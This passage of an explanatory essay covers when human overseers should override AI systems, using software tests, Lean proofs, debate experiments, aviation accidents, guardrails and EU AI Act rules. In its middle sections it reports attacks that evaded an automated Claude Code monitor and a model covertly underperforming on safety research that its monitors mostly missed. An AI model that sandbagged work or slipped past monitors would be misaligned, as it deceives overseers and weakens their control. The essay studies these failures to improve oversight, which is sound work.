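A technical step that the overseer can't follow may still be easy to test. Suppose the agent also proposes rewriting a slow search on the retailer's website, and the new version looks wrong to the manager. The team can run both versions on a copy of the data to see whether they return the same products and which is faster. Similarly, a person who could never find the two prime factors of a 200-digit number can check proposed factors by multiplying them on a computer.

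Mathematics has the strictest checks. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which roughly means as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

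Experts judging this proof by how plausible it looked would have had little to compare it with, and might have mistaken its strangeness for a flaw, as the Go commentators did with AlphaGo's move 37. But OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Once Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions, so an expert's unease about an odd construction is no longer a reason to doubt it.

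People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the conjecture they care about. This is much easier than following the proof, and it uses knowledge that experts in the field already have. Similarly, the manager can't repeat the agent's analysis of the database, but they can see that "no program has read it in 90 days" is a different claim from "nobody needs it".

Most checks are weaker than Lean. Tests of a computer program, for example, cover only the cases someone thought of. Suppose 10% of an agent's programs are wrong, and all the correct programs pass the tests, along with one in ten of the wrong ones. A program that passes then has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If the overseer who flags 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones flags this program because of something the tests did not cover, the chance rises to about 12%. That would justify writing another test,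 but seldom rejecting the program outright.

Tests are also weaker evidence when the agent wrote them. If it misunderstood the request, its program and tests may share the misunderstanding. The program could then pass every test and still not do what the overseer asked, just as the hourly position plots on the *Royal Majesty* looked correct while the ship was off course.

Much important work has no such test. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model on a huge number of coding or mathematics problems because a computer can mark the answers. Training a model to choose a research direction is harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

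METR's latest tests show the same gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

When overseers cannot check an AI's work directly and must use their own judgment, the AI tends to have less of an advantage over them, so their objections are more likely to be right. But METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. The staff who rejected the designs were specialists, and a manager without their experience might have found the same designs convincing, especially because errors are hard to spot when they are expressed fluently.

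### Blind spots in stronger systems

A system can be better than every human on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would notice. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat their program.

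The program wins by letting KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a small group of the program's stones, then slowly surrounding the ring from outside. A group is captured when it has no empty points left next to it. KataGo somehow fails to detect the danger to the ring until it is too late, and loses all of those stones at once. A human can see the danger by counting the empty points. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

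Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three later defences against the trick in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They tested a version of KataGo that had trained on examples of it, trained another through repeated rounds against new attackers, and built a third on a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

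Researchers found this weakness by building an opponent to search for it, and ordinary games rarely reach such positions. Overseers therefore should not override KataGo whenever its moves look strange. But an overseer who can point to something simple and checkable, such as a large group with two empty points left, should not assume that a superhuman program has accounted for it.

Blind spots matter most when someone is trying to exploit them. The safety company Apollo Research devised attacks that got past Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. When Apollo tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the old version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version would have caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately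 difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

People sometimes notice failures that automated checks miss. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its staff had noticed a model doing poor work on some safety research, which its automated monitors mostly missed.

### AI help for the overseer

Overseers can also use AI to help them judge AI, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that when people can't efficiently judge a piece of work, the aim is to turn the hard judgment into an easier one that they can make reliably. An AI assistant might point out faults in the work to the person. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the person decides which has the better case.

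Debate should favour the truth if it is easier to expose a false claim than to defend it. A person who can't find the fault in a long argument may recognise it once an opponent points to the exact step. AISI describes early experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language, or with long arguments whose flaws were too hard to find. Researchers have since proposed a form of debate meant to avoid this problem, but AISI's agenda lists testing it on people as future work.

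The results with human judges are fairly encouraging. In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, people answered questions about a long text they could not read, while experts who could read it argued about the answer. Judges who heard two experts debate were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges who heard a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested debate with AI systems in place of human experts. People judged disputed factual claims after hearing either a debate between two AI systems or advice from one. On claims about Covid-19, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate. Those who started with mainstream beliefs gained about 15 points, and sceptics, whose first opinions were mostly wrong, gained about 5.

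Both experiments compared debate with a single adviser who might be arguing for a falsehood. Jones and colleagues found that such advisers can be very persuasive, so some of debate's advantage may come from protecting people against them. The Covid-19 claims were also easy enough for an ordinary reader to follow. It is unclear whether debate would help someone judge 2,000 lines of code, where they might not understand even a correct criticism.

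What an AI assistant shows people also affects how well they judge when to trust it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to check whether AI-written statements were true. People were more accurate with an AI assistant, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at deciding when to trust it when it showed only the search results and evidence it had found.

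The retailer's manager could apply this by asking a second AI to look for evidence that somebody needs the database. If the second AI finds last January's email from the auditors, the manager can read it and decide. If it only replies that the deletion looks safe, the manager has learned much less, partly because AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

These experiments used tasks on which researchers knew the right answer, so they can't show how well the methods will work on problems that no human can solve. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, still lists how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones as an open question.

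### Whether people should ever give up the final decision

If AI systems keep improving, their overseers' objections will be wrong more and more often. In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should eventually hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

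Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. A few days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

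Amodei's distinction between giving up control of single decisions and giving up the power to take them back is useful, whatever one makes of the dispute. A passenger has no time to judge whether a driverless car is right to brake, and would probably cause more accidents by grabbing the wheel. A city can let the car make that decision and still ban driverless cars next month if too many people get hurt.

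The case for letting an AI make individual decisions is strong where its record is better than the overseer's, unless its rare errors are very harmful. Requiring a human decision in every case means accepting more mistakes, some of which could be fatal.

An AI system's accuracy does not determine what a society should aim for, and a good record does not prove that the system will behave well in untested situations. The right to override a system matters most when people are unsure of its aims or its error rate, and they would need to be confident about both to give up that right permanently. Millions of games would not have justified that confidence even in the Go program KataGo, because researchers found its weakness only by building an opponent to look for it.

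## Rules for overriding, and steps short of an override

An overseer who doubts an output usually has options besides immediately accepting or overriding it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of air traffic control, where AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of collisions and recommend routes that avoid them. A controller can accept a recommendation, or reject it and rely on their own judgment. They can also change part of it, ask a pilot, supervisor or ground staff to verify it, switch off one function of the tool and work by hand, call technical support, or log the problem for later.

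A simple calculation shows when it is worth finding out more. Take an overseer whose alarm means an 11% chance that the output is wrong, in a job where a missed error does ten times as much harm as a harmful override. If a harmful override costs one unit, accepting the output costs 1.08 units on average and overriding it costs 0.89. A check that reveals the truth avoids both losses, so it is worth making if it costs less than 0.89 units. In general, the most a check can be worth is the smaller of these two amounts:

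chance of an error × cost of a missed error

chance of no error × cost of a harmful override

A check is therefore most useful when the two amounts are nearly equal, and of little use when the evidence already clearly favors one option.

Checking flagged outputs also takes time. If 1% of the AI's outputs are wrong, this overseer flags 555 outputs in 10,000. At five minutes each, checking them all takes about 46 hours and finds 60 errors.

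### Steps between accepting and overriding

The quickest step is usually to ask what the output is based on, which may take only a minute or two. The best questions are about inputs, such as which records the software read and how old they were. For predicted flight paths, Gaube and colleagues suggest storing the wind estimates and route calculations so that an expert can trace why a prediction was right or wrong. Asking the system to justify its output is riskier, because a fluent explanation can persuade an overseer to drop a sound objection. Asking about inputs is better than overriding when the overseer only suspects that the system lacks a fact.

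If the decision depends on one fact, the overseer can check that fact independently. A nurse who doubts a discharge plan can phone an elderly patient's daughter to ask whether anyone will be at home with him. This takes a few minutes and is better than an override if the answer could change the decision. The source must not rely on the same data as the system. Air traffic controllers, for example, can compare a tool's predictions with flight strips, which record the details of each flight, and with alerts from ground staff.

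When no single fact would settle the matter, a second opinion may help. For example, a colleague might be as good as the first overseer at spotting errors, judge the case without hearing the first opinion, and make independent mistakes. If that colleague also suspects an error, the chance of one rises from 11% to 59%. If not, it falls to about 5%. The gain is smaller if both people tend to suspect the same outputs. A second opinion also takes another skilled person's time, and each reviewer may leave the responsibility to the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues noticed when they applied their framework to a hiring process with two official overseers.

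Delay makes sense when more information is coming and waiting does little harm. Many European pilots use a procedure called FOR-DEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath et al., 2023) explains that the dash represents a pause before choosing. But putting off a decision can eliminate options. The paper describes Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378, which burned too much fuel because its landing gear had not fully retracted. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb to try for Vienna, and the plane ran short of fuel and crash-landed before the runway. An overseer who delays should set a time limit and decide in advance what to do when it runs out.

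Sometimes the overseer can let a smaller or reversible version of the action go ahead. When the AI agent wants to delete a retailer's old database in December, a manager who has never heard of the January audit could let it block access for two months but keep the data. The accountants would complain in January, when access could still be restored. Storage would cost $800, compared with an expected loss of $2,000 from deleting the database immediately. Limiting an action is better than blocking it when the limited version keeps most of the benefit and can be undone. But a compromise may work worse than either original plan. A controller who adjusts a recommended route, for instance, may avoid one conflict and create another.

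Taking the whole task back from the system usually has the greatest drawbacks, because the overseer loses the system's good outputs along with the bad ones and needs people who can still do the work. It is better than a single override when the problem looks like a fault that will affect the next case too. Gaube and colleagues note that many air traffic organisations keep basic backup systems that can do just enough to land every aircraft safely. Stopping an AI agent halfway through a task can leave files or accounts in a worse state than before it started, so its overseer should know beforehand where it can safely stop.

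### Überlingen: a crew that followed the controller

In some emergencies there is no time for any of these steps. Germany's federal air accident investigators, the BFU, describe one in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev airliner were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates its advice between aircraft so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

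TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, a controller in Zurich began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. As he finished, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the "climb" command. The instructor in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller, who could not know what TCAS had advised, repeated his instruction. Both planes kept descending until they collided, and all 71 people on board died.

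The controller was working alone at two screens while technicians serviced the equipment. He did not know that a visual alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, was out of use. His instruction came too late to keep the planes the required distance apart, but BFU concludes that it would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS instruction could also have worked alone, but the two together led to the collision.

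The Tupolev's crew had seen the other plane, but at night it is almost impossible to judge another aircraft's relative height by eye, and the two planes were closing at about 710 knots. The controller also told the crew that the traffic was on their right, when the Boeing was on their left. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* suggests that the crew may have thought there was a third aircraft that TCAS was not showing. That would have been a real reason to doubt the system. But the instructor had decided to descend before the controller made this mistake, so the mistake can explain only why the crew kept descending.

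The rules did not clearly forbid what the crew did. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had a clear note about pilots who respond contrary to TCAS, but it was in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Another ICAO document said nothing should stop captains from using their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's operating manual described keeping a lookout and following controllers' instructions as the most important way to avoid a collision. According to the German broadcaster DW, Russian officials said after the accident that their pilots should consider both the controller and the system before deciding for themselves.

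Seventeen months earlier, in January 2001, two Japan Airlines planes with 677 people on board had nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS, as the aviation writer James Albright recounts in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*. Under American rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS in such a conflict. ICAO later clarified its rules to say that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following TCAS would endanger the aircraft.

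BFU argues that a pilot in this position has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". It also rejects consulting the controller or other instruments first, because that could use up the time needed to avoid a collision.

### The 737 MAX: automation that crews needed to overrule

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX had an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. Nobody had told the pilots that MCAS existed. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found that MCAS relied on this one sensor and that it was faulty. The sensor was a replacement that had been badly calibrated, according to the Los Angeles Times'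 *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on a plane that was not stalling.

Here the crew had better evidence than the automation. The plane had a second sensor, which MCAS did not use, and the pilots could tell that the nose was moving when it shouldn't have been. They could also override the system with two switches that cut power to the motor MCAS used. Code7700's *case study lion air 610* argues that they could have survived by using these switches and adjusting the trim by hand. The pilots on the plane's previous flight had done this when they had similar trouble, and landed safely. But they left an incomplete entry in the defect log, and the airline did not fix the fault.

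Overriding MCAS was harder in practice. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' finding that the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve" the effects of the malfunction. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that a similar malfunction brought down another MAX in Ethiopia five months after the Lion Air crash, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian pilots did use the switches, but then could not adjust the trim by hand.

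### What each rule assumes

The TCAS rule depends on the system having better information than the crew about the other plane's height and what its pilots will do next. With seconds left on a dark night, it almost always does. The procedure for cutting off MCAS depended on the crew recognising from other evidence that the automation was acting on bad data, knowing which switches to use, and having time to use them. The pilots had better evidence than MCAS, but Boeing had not given them the knowledge to interpret it quickly.

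A fixed rule also makes people predictable. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen followed TCAS correctly and still died because the other crew did not. Even a captain with excellent judgment can add danger if other people's safety depends on predicting what the captain will do. Predictability matters much less for someone working alone, such as an analyst reviewing sales forecasts.

Discretion is hardest to justify when the system is rarely wrong, because even careful pilots may then reject more good advice than bad. However, the people who write fixed rules have to foresee the exceptions, and Zhang and colleagues point out that unusual events can require pilots to depart from procedures. The pilots they interviewed would not trust a decision aid blindly, but they also did not want to work out during an emergency how far to trust it. It therefore helps to decide beforehand what evidence will justify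 an override. Boeing's redesigned MCAS follows this principle by comparing two sensors and not acting if they disagree by too much.

### Limits set in advance

An organisation can also set limits on a system's decisions in advance. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, call such a limit a guardrail. In their example, software recommends a petrol price of $5.10 a gallon. The station manager knows that a nearby station charges $4.80 and sets a cap of $5.00, so the price becomes $5.00. The manager follows any recommendation below the cap. A manager can also set a floor, or use a floor and a cap together to set a range.

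A cap matters only when the algorithm goes above it. Its benefit is therefore the average, over all cases, of

(loss from the algorithm's decision − loss from using the cap), counted as zero when the algorithm stays below the cap

A cap that is always above the best decision can't do harm, because it only lowers decisions that were too high. But if it is far above, it rarely takes effect. A cap below the best decision can make good decisions worse. The ideal cap equals the best decision, which nobody knows in advance.

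Chen and colleagues find that a guardrail usually brings no benefit if the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the guardrail doesn't. Suppose an algorithm estimates demand by averaging past observations, which have a standard deviation of 20 units. With 50 observations, the paper's conditions guarantee that a fixed cap helps if it is no more than 2 units below true demand. With 5,000 observations, the limit for this guarantee falls to 0.2 units, an accuracy few managers' rules of thumb reach. A cap about 0.3 units too low then makes the estimates worse.

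The paper identifies three situations in which guardrails can help however much data the algorithm has: when it lacks information about competitors, uses the wrong model of how customers respond to prices, or learns from faulty data. For example, suppose an error adds 50 units to 10% of past sales records. With plenty of data, every forecast will then be about 5 units too high. If true demand never exceeds 200, a cap of 195 or more won't make any forecast worse, but a cap of 205 or more will have no effect. Even a well-chosen cap corrects only the highest forecasts and leaves the rest about 5 units too high.

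A guardrail can also help less than it first appears to. In the paper's example of a wrong pricing model, the best price is 4, and the manager's past experience suggests a range of 4 to 6. The algorithm's price is about 5.05, which is already inside that range, so the guardrail changes nothing.

These results come from mathematical models of simple decisions about a single number, so they are only a rough guide to AI agents. But they suggest using guardrails to stop extreme actions rather than to fine-tune ordinary ones. For example, a shop could let an agent pay refunds of up to $200 and require approval above that. The limit would still apply late in the day, when a person who had approved hundreds of requests might have stopped reading them.

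### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, be able to watch for faults, interpret outputs correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override an output, and decide in any particular situation not to use the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, it also requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law makes exceptions to this second requirement, for example in some policing and border control.

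None of these rules apply yet. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The European Parliament says this was partly because of delays in writing technical standards. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

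Article 14 sets no test for when to override and does not require anyone to count harmful overrides. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) complain more broadly, in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, that the Act gives developers limited practical guidance.

Article 14 covers what overseers can do, so it seems to leave room for rules about when they should do it. A company could keep a working stop button and still tell staff to follow the system in a defined type of emergency, as pilots do with TCAS. To choose such rules well, the company needs to know how its overseers' past decisions turned out. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep records of events but does not require overseers to write down their reasons.

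### How to log overrides

One purpose of a log is to tell the next people about a fault, as the incomplete entry before the Lion Air crash shows. A log can also show whether overrides improve results, but only if it contains more than a count of them. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example, developers analyse which recommendations controllers accepted and rejected. But a rejection does not prove that the system was wrong, so developers who retrain a system on rejections alone may teach it to copy the overseers' mistakes.

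Overseers should make most of the entry before anyone knows the outcome, because hindsight changes what people remember noticing. A useful entry would include:

- the system's version, its exact output and the data it used
- the overseer's own answer, and whether they formed it before seeing the system's
- whether they objected because of a missing fact, a different reading of the same facts, or a different goal
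- any fact they relied on, where it came from and whether they checked it
- how likely they thought an error was, in line with Meehl's proposal that clinicians record their confidence
- what they did, including any delay or partial limit
- what result would show that they were right, and when someone will look for it.

The hardest part of judging an override is finding out what would have happened without it. A company can test a rejected program or forecast directly. A hospital can't do this with a discharge plan, but it can ask independent clinicians to judge the case without telling them which recommendation came from the software, although they may make the same mistakes as the first overseer. When both options are acceptable and little is at stake, an organisation could choose between them at random in a small share of disagreements and compare the results.

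The log should also include a random sample of accepted outputs, because missed errors don't appear among the overrides. Suppose overseers review 10,000 outputs and override 100, and later checks show that 40 of those overrides were correct. The company then examines a random 300 of the 9,900 accepted outputs and finds three errors, which suggests about 99 missed errors in all. By this estimate, the overseers caught about 29% of the system's errors and overrode 0.6% of its correct outputs, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 47. The estimate is rough because the sample contained only three errors, and the true share caught could be anywhere from about 12% to 66%.

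The log is more useful if it also records the reason for each override. It might show, for example, that 30 of the 100 overrides relied on a fact the system lacked and 24 of those were right, while the other 70 were made because something looked wrong and only 16 of those were right. The company could then let overseers act immediately when they know such a fact, and ask them to check first when an output merely looks wrong. Managers should be careful about using the log to punish staff for mistaken overrides, because staff may start hiding their doubts.
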